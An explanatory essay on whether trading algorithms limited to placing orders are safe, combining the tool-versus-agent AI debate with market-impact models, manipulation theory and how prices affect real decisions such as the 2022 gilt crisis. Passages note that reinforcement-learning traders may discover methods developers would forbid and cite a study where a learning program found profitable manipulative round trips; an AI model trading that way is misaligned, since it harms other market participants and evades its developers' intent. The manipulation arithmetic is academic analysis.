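# Trading algorithms that can only place orders: how their effects reach prices and the economy

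## Few actions in a domain that touches everything: the question and the basic concepts

A trading algorithm is a computer program that buys and sells on a financial market without a person approving each trade. Banks, brokers, fund managers and specialist trading firms run such programs on markets for shares, bonds, currencies and other assets. A system's *action space* is the complete set of things it can do. For a pure trading algorithm this set is tiny, since it can only place an order, change an order that is still waiting, or cancel it. Each order carries a price and a quantity, so the number of possible messages is large, but every one of them is an instruction to an exchange.

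A chess engine also has a small action space, the legal moves. When it moves a bishop, only the position on the board changes, so chess is a *sealed domain*. When a trading algorithm buys a thousand shares, the price may change, and people far from the exchange use that price. A lender may demand more collateral because a borrower's pledged shares have fallen in value. A company's board may put off raising money. Other programs may trade on the new price within a fraction of a second. A market is therefore a *coupled domain*, meaning that its states cause changes outside it.

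A common argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is that narrow systems are safe. Calling a system "narrow" can involve two separate claims. The few-actions claim is that the system can do only a handful of things. The sealed-domain claim is that its actions change little outside the domain in which it works. Both claims are true of the chess engine, but only the few-actions claim is true of the trading algorithm. A developer who shows that a program can only send orders has therefore not shown how far the effects of those orders spread.

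| | Sealed domain | Coupled domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Confined actions** | A chess engine that can only make legal moves | A trading algorithm that can only place, change and cancel orders |
| **Broad actions** | A coding program that can run any software it likes on an isolated test machine | An AI assistant with a web browser, an email account and a bank account |

The columns differ by degree, and where a system falls depends on what people have attached to its domain. If banks wrote loans whose interest rate depended on the result of a chess game, the chess engine would move one cell to the right with no change to its code. Prices are coupled to so much because so many contracts, rules and habits refer to them.

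### The tool AI debate

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early and much-discussed case for safety through restriction in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He assessed the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of very intelligent machines, and complained that its staff had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

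Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a set of data D. A tool then summarizes the calculation for its user, including the likely results of A and the alternatives that also scored well, while an agent carries out A. Programmers can leave out the execution if they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky thought was possible for nearly all existing software. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, since none of its code instructs it to increase P in the world.

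By this test a trading algorithm is an agent, however short its list of actions. A tool would display "buy 1,000 shares" on a screen, whereas a trading algorithm buys the shares itself. Karnofsky's proposal is therefore related to the few-actions claim but distinct from it. He relied on a person standing between the program's output and the world, while the few-actions claim relies on the list of actions being short. He came closer to that claim when he discussed how a tool might gather data, because he allowed it a fixed set of simple, safe actions, which people could expand by experiment, one domain at a time.

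In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied that tools will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. The essay gives an example from high-frequency trading, in which programs trade within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of the time each decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole system at most twice as fast. A competitor who removes the human does not face this limit. Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more than one that passively receives its data. An agent can also imitate a tool by only reporting, so the best agent should at least match the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

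The economic argument looks right about trading, because a person can't use advice about a price gap that closes in a few milliseconds. The argument from intelligence weakens the few-actions claim much less, because most of the actions Gwern lists happen inside the computation or the training, such as choosing which part of an input to attend to, which examples to learn from, and how to set the learning rate. A program could make all these choices and still have no way to act on the world except by sending orders.

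Gwern also criticized reliance on human checks, because people check a program's advice less as they come to trust it, and a summary can leave out the one drawback that mattered. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related objection that developers cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one, because training for effectiveness tends to make systems behave more like agents. This is a problem for any restriction that depends on a system's good character. The restriction on a pure trading algorithm depends instead on its having no connections except the one it uses to place orders, and it holds as long as that is really the case.

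Google Maps is an awkward example for Karnofsky. The software takes no action on the road, but as Gwern pointed out, countless drivers follow its routes and so change the traffic it reports. They can make that traffic worse, because a road network can slow down for everyone when each driver takes their own fastest route. Google Maps therefore has almost no action space, in a domain that is thoroughly coupled. A market price works in much the same way, since it matters because of what people do after they read it.

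### Separating the actions from the surroundings

More recent writers have separated the two halves of narrowness, though not always consistently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an agent's "efficacy" from E.0 to E.5 by combining how much control it has within its environment with how consequential that environment is. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, scores only E.1 because its environment is a simulated board. A Waymo self-driving car is also a specialist, but it scores E.4. An agent with constrained powers in a physical environment scores E.3, as does one with intermediate powers in an environment where people carry out the effects.

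A consequential setting can therefore make up for a weak agent. Yet in discussing generality, the range of tasks that an agent can handle, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that highly specialized agents are "unlikely to generate systemic effects across multiple sectors". This is almost exactly the narrowness argument, and their own grid gives it little support. The range of tasks that a program performs is different from the number of sectors that depend on its output. Their claim may still be sound as a rule of thumb, since most specialized software does things like summarize documents, which matters to few people outside the office, but markets are the obvious place to look for exceptions.

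Markets also fit poorly into the grid's three environments, which are simulated, mediated (where all effects pass through people) and physical. An exchange is not a simulation, and no machine there handles physical objects. It is only partly mediated, because an order can execute with no person in between, though most of the wider effects of a price pass through people or other programs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as a first heuristic and call for sector-by-sector analysis, which is a fair answer to this objection.

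Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute classified 177,436 software tools that developers had published for AI agents (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026). One rating records whether a tool works in a narrow, constrained environment or a general one, such as a web browser. Another records the stakes, based on an occupational database that scores the impact of decisions in each line of work from 0 to 100. A tool that can only transfer cryptocurrency is rated both narrow and high-stakes, and a tool for executing financial trades is also rated high-stakes. High stakes are not the same as coupling, though, because a mistaken transfer can ruin the owner of the money without changing any price.

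Governments have begun to include the action half of the distinction in their guidance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action space from its autonomy, meaning its freedom to decide when and how to act. It then sorts tools by the systems they reach: isolated test environments that can affect nothing else, the organization's internal systems, and external systems. It also distinguishes agents that may only read from a system from those that may also write to it. Under this scheme, a trading algorithm has permission to write to one external system, in one format, so a firm that followed the advice to restrict an agent's tools would have almost nothing left to restrict. The framework lists disruption to connected systems and cascades from agent to agent among the risks, but its classification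 of tools stops at the system the agent acts on directly, and problems with prices may start one step beyond that system.

Restricting an algorithm to placing orders is still useful. The algorithm cannot write to a journalist, copy itself to another computer or hire anyone. Its messages take so few forms that a broker can check each one against price and size limits before it reaches the exchange, which makes its actions easier to inspect than those of most other AI systems.

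### How an order meets a price

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a *limit order book*, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A *limit order* is an instruction to trade at a given price or better. If nobody will trade at that price, the order waits in the book. A *market order* is an instruction to trade at once at the best prices available. A *cancellation* withdraws a waiting order.

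Take a company whose shares last traded at $50.00, with this book:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $50.20 | 600 |
| Sell | $50.10 | 500 |
| Sell | $50.05 | 200 |
| Sell | $50.00 | 300 |
| Buy | $49.98 | 400 |
| Buy | $49.97 | 700 |

An algorithm now sends a market order to buy 1,000 shares. The exchange fills it from the cheapest offer upward: 300 shares at $50.00, 200 at $50.05 and 500 at $50.10. The buyer pays $50,060, which is $60 more than 1,000 shares would have cost at the displayed price of $50.00. The average price is $50.06 a share. The order has used up three price levels. The last trade was at $50.10, and the cheapest remaining offer is $50.20.

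If the company has 100 million shares, a purchase of about $50,000 has raised its market value at the last price from $5.00 billion to $5.01 billion. The new price may not last, since sellers may return with offers near $50.00 within a second. How much of the change remains depends on why they think the buyer bought.

A price can also move without a trade. If the owner of the 300 shares at $50.00 had cancelled that order, the cheapest offer would have risen to $50.05. All three of the algorithm's actions can therefore change what other people see.

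This market depends on two kinds of trader. A *market maker* continually offers both to buy and to sell, in this book at $49.98 and $50.00, and earns the two-cent difference whenever a seller and a buyer each accept. The market maker risks buying just before the price drops. *Arbitrage* is buying an asset where its price is low and selling the same asset, or a close equivalent, where the price is higher. If the purchase above leads somebody to bid $50.08 on this exchange while another exchange still has shares on offer at $50.01, an arbitrageur can buy there, sell here and keep seven cents a share before fees. That trading pulls the two prices together and carries the effect of the original order to an exchange the algorithm had no connection with.

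### Four kinds of trading program

People use "trading algorithm" for programs that have little in common beyond their orders, and four kinds need separate names.

A *fixed-rule router* passes customers' orders to exchanges according to rules that a programmer wrote in advance. It sends each order to the exchange with the cheapest offer and sends any unfilled part to the next exchange. The router may compare a few quotes, but it is not designed to maximize a score. IMDA notes that software agents running on fixed rules are not new. In 2012, a router lost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, about $460 million.

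A *target-tracking execution algorithm* splits one large order into many small ones and paces them to stay near a target, such as a fixed share of all trading in the market. Like a thermostat, it measures how far it is from the target and corrects the difference. Elaborate versions compute the cheapest schedule for an order, which is a limited form of optimization, but simple ones don't compare plans. A simple version made heavy sales during the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

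A *learned profit maximizer* is a trading program trained by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error. The program trades through many simulated or historical sessions with profit as its reward, and the training procedure makes the orders that earned more reward more likely. The developers do not write the strategy themselves. Training favors whatever made a profit, including methods the developers would have forbidden had they thought of them.

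The last kind is the *language-model agent with tools*, a model trained on text that receives a goal in words, plans steps toward it and calls outside functions to carry them out. Stein expects such agents to be more adaptive than traditional execution software. They optimize loosely, planning toward an instruction rather than computing the maximum of a formula. They are limited to placing orders only if the order function is their only tool, and a developer may well add web search and email.

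The router fits neither of Karnofsky's categories. His tool and his agent both calculate a maximum, which the tool reports and the agent acts on. The router acts without maximizing anything, and a simple execution algorithm does little more. The worries that drive the tool AI debate, about systems that deceive people or gather power in pursuit of a goal, don't apply to such programs. Yet several of the best-known market accidents involved them. Those accidents are evidence about coupling, or how far the effects of a few badly judged orders can spread. Evidence on whether a program will discover harmful uses for a short list of actions has to come from learned profit maximizers and language-model agents instead.

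## How an order moves a price, and when a trader can profit from its own effect

A trade moves the price both by using up standing offers and through what other traders infer from it. A buyer may know something, such as an unannounced takeover bid. Market makers lose money if they keep selling at the old price to better-informed buyers, so they raise their prices after purchases and lower them after sales, even though many buyers know nothing special.

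### Kyle's linear model

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, turned this inference into an equation. His simplest version has one round of trading in an asset of uncertain value. An insider knows the value. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the net total of everyone's orders, the *order flow*, and set the price equal to their best estimate of the value given that total. If the value and the noise trades both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, then

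price = p₀ + λ × order flow, with λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ)

Here p₀ is the estimate before trading, σᵥ is the standard deviation of the asset's value, and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. If σᵥ is $2 and σᵤ is 10,000 shares, lambda is $0.0001 per share, so a net purchase of 10,000 shares raises the price by $1. Kyle called 1/λ the *depth* of the market. More noise trading makes a market deeper, because a purchase is then weaker evidence that someone has private information about the asset's value.

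An insider who knows that the share is worth $4 more than p₀ does best by buying 20,000 shares. This raises the expected price by $2, half the gap, and earns an expected $40,000. A larger order would raise the price so much that the insider's expected profit would fall.

In Kyle's model, market makers cannot tell whose orders they are filling, so a program that buys 10,000 shares because of a bug moves the price as far as an insider who buys 10,000.

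### The square-root law

Kyle's straight line follows from his assumptions about the distributions. Measurements of large orders give a curve instead. Funds usually split a large *parent order* into many small *child orders*, and the average price change over the whole parent order is close to

impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

where Q is the size of the parent order, V is the volume that the whole market trades in a day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change), and Y is a constant of around 1. Take a share that typically moves 2% in a day. With Y equal to 1, an order for 1% of the daily volume moves its price by about 0.2%. An order four times as large moves it by about 0.4%, only twice as far.

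The most thorough test is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024). They had records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with identifiers that let them follow individual trading desks. They treated consecutive market orders in the same direction from one desk as a single parent order. The exponent averaged 0.489 across 2,299 stock samples, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. Their method also gave 0.489 on simulated prices that obey an exact square root, so the shortfall probably comes from the estimation. The average for 1,293 active traders, each measured separately, was 0.493.

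Evidence from other markets is less direct, because researchers rarely know who sent which order. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) recovered the curve for European index futures and Paris shares by grouping anonymous trades into artificial parent orders. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reconstructed parent orders in Apple shares over 178 trading days and found that a square root fits much better than a straight line. Because the Apple study covers one stock and fixed the exponent at one half in advance, it supports the general shape more than the exact exponent. Sato and Kanazawa expect a straight line for very small orders, and the European data are consistent with one below about five millionths of the daily volume.

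Impact hardly depends on how a trader splits the parent order or how fast the trader executes it, according to *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026). An order that makes up 0.1% of market trading while it runs has about the same impact as an order of equal size that makes up 1%. Impact also decays toward zero after the order ends.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Bonart argued that other traders learn the statistical pattern in each participant's orders and adjust until prices are unpredictable again. Bouchaud and colleagues object that orders are anonymous, so traders could not plausibly pick out each participant's pattern. They favor a mechanical explanation in which the volumes bought and sold must balance. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports this explanation with data from Tokyo. There, the effect of even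 a single child order on the price grows with the square root of the order's size, then fades with the inverse square root of time. If the mechanical explanation is right, an order can move a price without anyone inferring anything from it.

### Trading fast or slowly

A fund that has to sell a large holding wants to limit how far its own orders push down the price. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) presents the standard model of this problem, which splits market impact into two parts. *Permanent impact* changes the price for everyone and lasts at least until the fund has finished selling. *Temporary impact* lowers the price only for the shares the fund is selling at that moment, and buyers return before the next sale.

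Suppose the fund has 100,000 shares to sell, and the price typically moves by $1 in a day. Selling them all lowers the price permanently by 10 cents. Selling at a pace of 100,000 shares a day costs another 5 cents a share in temporary impact, and twice the pace costs twice as much. At a steady pace, and leaving out fees and the spread between buying and selling prices, the model gives these figures:

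| Time taken | Permanent impact cost | Temporary impact cost | Standard deviation of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | $5,000 | $10,000 | about $41,000 |
| One day | $5,000 | $5,000 | about $58,000 |
| Two days | $5,000 | $2,500 | about $82,000 |

Doubling the selling period halves the temporary cost, but the fund then holds shares for longer while their price fluctuates. The permanent cost is the same in every row because permanent impact is linear in this version of the model and the fund sells the same total number of shares.

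Almgren and Chriss minimized the expected cost plus a penalty for its variance. A seller who doesn't mind risk should sell at a constant pace, while a cautious seller should sell heavily at the start and then taper off. A little of this front-loading reduces the variance noticeably and barely raises the expected cost.

The best schedule is also static, meaning that a program can compute all of it before the first order and follow it without adjustment. Random price changes in the model have no pattern, so nothing the seller sees while trading is a reason to change the plan. Almgren and Chriss warned that a static schedule fails if an unexpected event changes how the market behaves.

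The square-root evidence raises a doubt about the model, because if speed has little effect on impact, trading slowly may save less than the table suggests, at least for orders that are a small part of the market. Almgren and Chriss thought the linear formula for temporary impact was the most doubtful part of their approximation.

### When a round trip makes money

For a fund that only sells, moving the price is purely a cost, but a trader who buys and later sells might profit from it. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, worked out when this is possible. They defined a *round trip* as a series of trades in which the total amounts bought and sold are equal, and a *price manipulation* as a round trip with a positive expected profit, whatever the trader's intent. Their trader knows how trades affect prices but has no information about the asset's value, so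 any expected profit has to come from the trades' effect on prices.

They proved that if permanent impact stays the same over time, and the trader can trade often enough, only linear permanent impact rules out manipulation. The proof shows how to exploit every other shape:

- If large orders move the price less than proportionally, buy in small pieces and sell in one block.
- If large orders move it more than proportionally, buy in blocks and sell in small pieces.
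- If purchases move the price more than sales of the same size, buy and sell in equal pieces.

Suppose an order's effect on the price grows less than proportionally with the order's size. A share starts at 100, and each order is filled at the midpoint between the prices before and after it. A trader buys one unit four times, and each purchase raises the price by 1. The fills are at 100.5, 101.5, 102.5 and 103.5, which is 8 more in total than four units would have cost at the starting price. The trader then sells all four units in one order.

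| | Linear impact | Square-root impact |
|---|---|---|
| Price after the four purchases | 104 | 104 |
| Total paid | 408 | 408 |
| Price drop from selling 4 at once | 4 | √4 = 2 |
| Sale price per unit | 102 | 103 |
| Total received | 408 | 412 |
| Profit | 0 | 4 |
| Final price | 100 | 102 |

With square-root impact, the trader earns 4 and leaves the price 2 higher just by placing orders, although nobody has learned anything about the company. Repeating the trades would earn another 4 and raise the price to 104. Reversing them, by selling borrowed shares one at a time and buying them back in a block, would earn the same amount and push the price down.

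The example applies the square root to each order separately and makes the effect permanent. The measured square-root law describes a whole parent order, so it does not imply that real markets work like the example. If the four purchases count as one parent order, the price rises by 2 instead of 4. The trader pays about 5.1 above the starting value, gets back 4 from the sale, and loses about 1.1. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) makes this point formally with a model in which permanent impact is curved in the size of the overall transaction, yet no round trip is profitable on average.

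Even when impact is linear, a trader can profit from its own effect on the price if the market's depth changes over time. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, a price starts at 10, each unit bought in the first two periods raises it by 1, and trades in the third period don't move it. A trader can buy one unit at 11 and another at 12 while the market is thin, then sell both at 12 once it is deep, for a profit of 1.

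### Impact that fades

Huberman and Stanzl's theorem concerns the part of impact that stays. In 2010 the financial mathematician Jim Gatheral asked what happens if all of it fades. Suppose that an order's initial effect grows as the speed of trading raised to the power δ, and that the effect remaining after a time t is proportional to t raised to the power −γ. Gatheral's main condition for ruling out profitable round trips, which *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (2014) takes up, is

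δ + γ ≥ 1

The more sharply curved the impact (a smaller δ), the faster it must fade (a larger γ), so that the price falls back before the trader can sell into it. With square-root impact, δ is one half, so γ must be at least one half. At least half of the remaining effect must then disappear each time the elapsed time quadruples. The Tokyo study estimated that a child order's impact grows with the square root of its size and fades with the inverse square root of time. These exponents fall right on the boundary if read as δ and γ. The match is only suggestive, because Gatheral's formula uses the speed of trading and the Tokyo study used the size of each order.

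The effect must also fade extremely fast at first. Exponential decay, in which a constant fraction of the effect disappears every second, starts too slowly and allows manipulation whenever impact is curved. Even a model that meets Gatheral's condition may still allow manipulation. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) extends the problem to several assets, where buying one also moves the price of another, and examines whether this creates profitable round trips that none of them would allow alone.

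### Why real markets seldom allow it

The profit of 4 in the example came from trading eight units, four bought and four sold. A cost of 0.5 per unit would reduce it to zero. Real traders pay fees, plus half the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) on each share they trade immediately.

Temporary impact adds a cost that grows with size, and the trick depends on one large sale. Suppose the trader multiplies every order in the round trip by s. With square-root permanent impact, the gain per share grows as √s. Temporary impact costs an amount per share proportional to s, while fees and the spread cost a fixed amount C. The profit per share is then

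A√s − Bs − C

where A and B are positive constants that depend on the market. Small round trips lose money to fees and the spread, and large ones lose it to temporary impact. Some size in between is profitable only if A² is greater than 4BC. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, prove that temporary impact limits the profit in a similar model, in which their learning program found profitable round trips.

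Volatility makes any remaining profit hard to detect. Suppose a round trip earns 5 cents a share on average, but random price changes during the trip have a standard deviation of $1 a share. A trader would need about 1,600 trips to be reasonably confident that the average was above zero, which would take more than six years at one trip a day. The market's depth would probably change in that time.

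Other traders also compete for the profit. If a price has risen without news, they can sell before the manipulator does and bring it down early. Market makers who notice a pattern of small purchases followed by a block sale can lower the price they will pay for the block. Huberman and Stanzl observed that several published estimates of curved impact, if taken literally, imply that manipulation is feasible. They suggested that the estimates might be wrong because immediate impact was confused with permanent impact, or because impact was assumed to stay constant over time. The later evidence that impact fades supports their suggestion.

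However, competitors cannot always tell a manipulator's purchases from an informed buyer's, and they lose money when they sell to an informed buyer. They offer less protection against manipulation in a thinly traded asset, where few people are watching and one trader's orders can be a large part of the day's volume.

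## How prices change real decisions: investment, takeovers, credit and forced sales

When one investor buys shares from another, the company that issued them gets none of the money. If a trading algorithm pushes the share price down by 5%, the company has as much cash as before and its factories keep running. The fall matters only if it changes someone's decision. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviews twenty years of research on whose decisions change. Managers, lenders and regulators may learn from a price, have contracts that depend on it, or simply anchor on it. A price also matters directly when a company sells new shares, a bidder wants to buy the whole company, or a lender holds the shares as collateral.

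### Managers who learn from their own share price

Bond and colleagues argue that chief executives can learn from their company's share price as long as they don't already know everything relevant to their decisions. Thousands of traders may together know more than the executive about customers, competitors or the state of the economy, even if none of them knows the company nearly as well.

Suppose a company announces that it will buy a rival, and its own shares fall. The manager may conclude that traders have seen a problem with the deal, and drop it. Jennings and Mazzeo (1991) found no sign that managers do this. But Luo (2005) used a much larger sample and found that, when a deal was still reversible and outsiders plausibly knew something the manager didn't, companies were far more likely to cancel it after a bad market reaction.

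Ordinary investment is harder to study, because a company with good prospects will have both a high share price and a lot of investment, whether or not anyone looks at the price. Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2007), in *Price Informativeness and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price*, therefore asked whether investment follows the price more closely where the price contains more private information. Leaving out the control variables, they estimated

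investment = β₁ × Q + β₂ × (information × Q)

where Q is roughly the company's market value divided by the book value of its assets, measured a year earlier. Investment means capital spending plus research and development, as a percentage of assets. If managers learn from prices, β₂ should be positive.

They measured private information in two ways. The first was the share of a stock's daily movements that the market and the stock's industry do not explain. The second was the estimated probability that a trade comes from an informed trader, which is high for stocks with many days of unusually lopsided buying or selling.

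Their main sample had 68,277 yearly observations of 7,268 American companies between 1981 and 2001. When Q was higher by 1, a company with a typical amount of private information in its price invested about 3.5% of assets more. This sensitivity was 19% higher for a company at the 75th percentile of the first information measure than for one at the 25th. With the second measure, which was available for fewer companies, the difference was 21%. The pattern remained when they controlled for how much managers probably knew already, using signs such as insiders' trades in their company's shares.

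Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they were testing jointly whether their measures capture private information and whether managers learn from it. Companies with a lot of private information in their prices may also depend on the stock market for some other reason, so the result fits the learning explanation well but doesn't prove it.

Economists have long disagreed about whether these effects are large. In 1990 Morck, Shleifer and Vishny found that share returns add little to a statistical explanation of investment once sales and cash flow are included, and concluded that the market was something of a sideshow. Bond and colleagues reply that a manager might ignore the price in most years and still avoid a disaster by heeding it once, which would barely show in an average. They add that in the same data, a three-year return one standard deviation above average went with 31% higher investment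 growth, when the average growth over three years was 48%.

Managers who learn from share prices can also be misled by them. Like the market makers in Kyle's model, a manager cannot tell whether an informed trader moved the price. Even a rational manager may therefore cancel a good project because somebody else's forced sale lowered the price, and a trader who has bet against the shares can profit from the cancellation.

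### Raising money, paying with shares and borrowing

A company that needs $100 million for a project and can sell shares at $50 has to issue 2 million of them. At $40 it has to issue 2.5 million. If it already has 20 million shares, the new investors end up with 9.1% of the company at $50 and 11.1% at $40. The existing owners may decide that the project isn't worth that much dilution.

A company with plenty of cash can wait for a better price, so this effect should be strongest among companies short of money. Baker, Stein and Wurgler found this in 2003, but the relation disappeared when Bakke and Whited (2010) corrected for errors in measuring Q. The pattern that Chen and colleagues attribute to learning remained after the same correction. They also sorted companies into five groups by how constrained they were, and concluded that funding and learning both matter. The evidence for the funding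 channel is therefore weaker than you would expect from its simple arithmetic.

Companies can also pay for acquisitions with their own shares. Buying a $1 billion business takes 20 million shares if they trade at $50, or 25 million if they trade at $40. If $50 was too high, the company has paid with overpriced shares, and it keeps the business even after its share price falls.

Lenders watch share prices too. According to Bond and colleagues, share prices influence credit-rating agencies, whose ratings affect how easily a company can borrow. Normally, when some shareholders sell, the price falls and others have more reason to buy. But if lenders cut their funding when the price falls, the selling damages the company itself. A shareholder who expects others to sell then has a reason to sell first, which can turn ordinary selling into a run.

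Bank regulators who rely on market prices face a different problem, because traders anticipate rescues. Suppose a bank is worth 100 if healthy and 60 if troubled, and the government will restore a troubled bank to 100. Traders who expect the rescue will pay 100 in either case, so the government cannot tell from the price whether the bank needs help and needs some information of its own.

### Low prices and takeovers

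A bidder usually has to offer a target's shareholders more than the market price, about 40% more on average. If the market price is 10% too low, the bidder can offer about 10% less, provided the shareholders do not realize the price is wrong. A low price should therefore attract bidders.

Earlier studies found little sign of this. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2011) argued in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* that expectations hide the effect. Traders who foresee a bid buy the shares in advance, pushing up the price, so a company about to receive a bid can look expensive.

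Edmans and colleagues first estimated how far each company traded below its potential. They usually set that potential at the valuation of the company at the 80th percentile of its industry, because a typical target's value plus the usual takeover premium ranks close to that level. They then looked for price falls unrelated to the companies themselves. When investors withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares in companies about which there may be no news. They calculated the sales that the withdrawals would mechanically imply instead of using the funds' actual sales, because a fund manager might choose what to sell with takeovers in mind. They also left out funds that specialize in one industry.

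The final sample contained 6,555 bids from 1980 to 2007, and the average chance of a company receiving a bid in a given year was about 6%. In a simple comparison, companies at the 75th percentile of discount were one percentage point more likely to receive a bid over the following year than those at the 25th. When Edmans and colleagues used the withdrawals to isolate the effect of the price, they estimated a difference of seven points. The price falls took about two years to reverse.

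Malcolm Wardlaw showed in 2020 that the withdrawal measure has a flaw. It divides the value of the implied sales, at the *previous* quarter's price, by the value of all trading in the *current* quarter:

pressure = (shares to be sold × old price) / (shares traded × new price)

Suppose withdrawals imply a sale of 10,000 shares, and 1 million shares trade during the quarter. If the price stays at $20, the pressure is 1%. If bad news about the company cuts the price to $16, the pressure is 1.25%, although the implied sale is still 10,000 shares. Companies with falling prices therefore seem to be under more pressure from withdrawals, even though the measure was meant to identify price falls unrelated to the company. Wardlaw found that much of the apparent effect on prices disappeared once he removed the share's own return from the measure.

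This criticism removes most of the support for the seven-point estimate and affects every other study that used the same measure. The one-point association does not depend on fund withdrawals, but it doesn't establish cause either. Luo's work on cancelled deals and Chen and colleagues' work on investment used other methods, so the criticism does not apply to them. A low price probably attracts some bidders, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

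### Pay and contracts written on prices

Shareholders often pay managers partly in shares, so a manager may care about the price without learning anything from it. The manager's incentives then depend on how closely the price follows the manager's actions. If a project adds $1 to the company's expected cash flows but traders can't see it, the price rises by less than $1, and a manager paid in shares will invest too little. Random price movements also weaken the motive to do difficult work that brings returns later.

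In 2001 American stock exchanges cut the smallest possible price step from one sixteenth of a dollar to one cent, which made shares easier to trade. Bond and colleagues report that Fang, Noe and Tice used this change as a natural experiment and found that it raised company values, especially where managers' pay depended heavily on the share price.

Other contracts depend on the price at a set time. A stock option may pay out according to the closing price on its last day, and many currency contracts settle at a rate calculated from a few minutes of trading around 4 p.m. in London. The holder of a cash-settled option to buy 1 million shares at $50 receives $100,000 if the shares close at $50.10 and nothing if they close at $49.90. An algorithm that moves the closing price by those 20 cents transfers $100,000 from one party to the other, even if the move reverses at the next opening.

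### Margin calls and forced sales

Lenders who hold shares or bonds as collateral revalue them daily or more often. If the value has fallen too far, the lender makes a *margin call*, a demand for more cash or collateral. A borrower who has neither must sell. On blockchains, programs can sell the collateral without anyone's approval.

The size of the forced sale follows from the borrower's *leverage*, which is total assets divided by the borrower's own money. Suppose a fund holds assets worth A at leverage L, and has to return to that leverage after the price falls by a fraction d. It must sell

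(L − 1) × d × A

A fund without debt has L = 1 and sells nothing. A fund with £100 million of its own money and £200 million of borrowed money has L = 3. If its £300 million of bonds lose 20%, it has £240 million of bonds and £40 million of its own money left. To get back to a leverage of 3, it has to sell £120 million of bonds and keep the other £120 million.

That sale lowers the price again. If each pound of sales lowers the price by a fraction k, an initial fall of d causes a further fall of about m × d, where m = k(L − 1)A. Each further fall forces more sales, and the total fall is roughly d / (1 − m) if m is below 1. If m is one half, an initial fall of 4% becomes a total fall of 8%. If m is 1 or more, the selling continues until an outside buyer steps in.

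British pension funds came close to this in September 2022. Many owed pensions decades into the future and used *liability-driven investment* (LDI) funds to hold long-dated British government bonds, known as gilts, whose value moves in line with the value of those pensions. The LDI funds borrowed against gilts to buy more of them. On September 23 the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and gilt prices dropped. Lenders demanded more collateral from the LDI funds, whose pension fund investors often needed days to send cash. The LDI funds sold gilts instead, which lowered prices further and led to more demands for collateral.

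According to the Bank of England, the four-day rise in the yield on 30-year gilts was more than twice as large as any since 2000. (A bond's yield rises as its price falls.) Fund managers told the Bank that several LDI funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning. On September 28 the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day, and by October 14 it had bought £19.3 billion. Bank researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to forced selling.

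Leverage and the rules on collateral, not trading algorithms, caused the forced sales. People made the main decisions, and prices first fell in response to real news about government borrowing. The pension funds ran short of cash, and the collateral rules then forced them to sell. They were not becoming insolvent, since higher yields also reduced the present value of the pensions they owed. The same rules would have forced the same sales if a faulty program had caused an equally large fall in prices.

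The episode also changed public policy. The Bank postponed its planned gilt sales by about a month, and in 2023 it recommended that LDI funds hold enough reserves to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. The government withdrew most of the tax cuts within four weeks. It is impossible to say how far the forced selling contributed to this reversal, because gilts would have fallen somewhat without it.

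### A temporary price and a permanent change

Gilt prices recovered much of their loss once the Bank of England stepped in, but buildings and machines financed when asset prices were high remain after those prices fall. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) offers a theory of how a temporary overvaluation could leave an economy with permanently more capital.

In his model, investment depends on q, the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it:

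growth rate of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ

where δ is the rate at which capital wears out and ψ is the strength of the response to valuations. The capital in question includes AI systems that do work people used to do. As it accumulates, more income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger part of it as they get richer. More saving lowers the return that investors demand, and a lower required return can support a larger stock of capital.

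The economy can therefore settle at a low level of capital or at a high one. Investors who price everything correctly will never move it from the low level to the high one, but overly optimistic investors might, because the high prices they pay speed up investment. Their optimism fades as the extra returns fail to appear. If enough capital is in place by then, valuations fall but the economy continues to the high level. If not, prices crash and the economy drifts back to where it started. A modest error that persists can therefore do more to move the economy to the high level than a large one that investors quickly correct.

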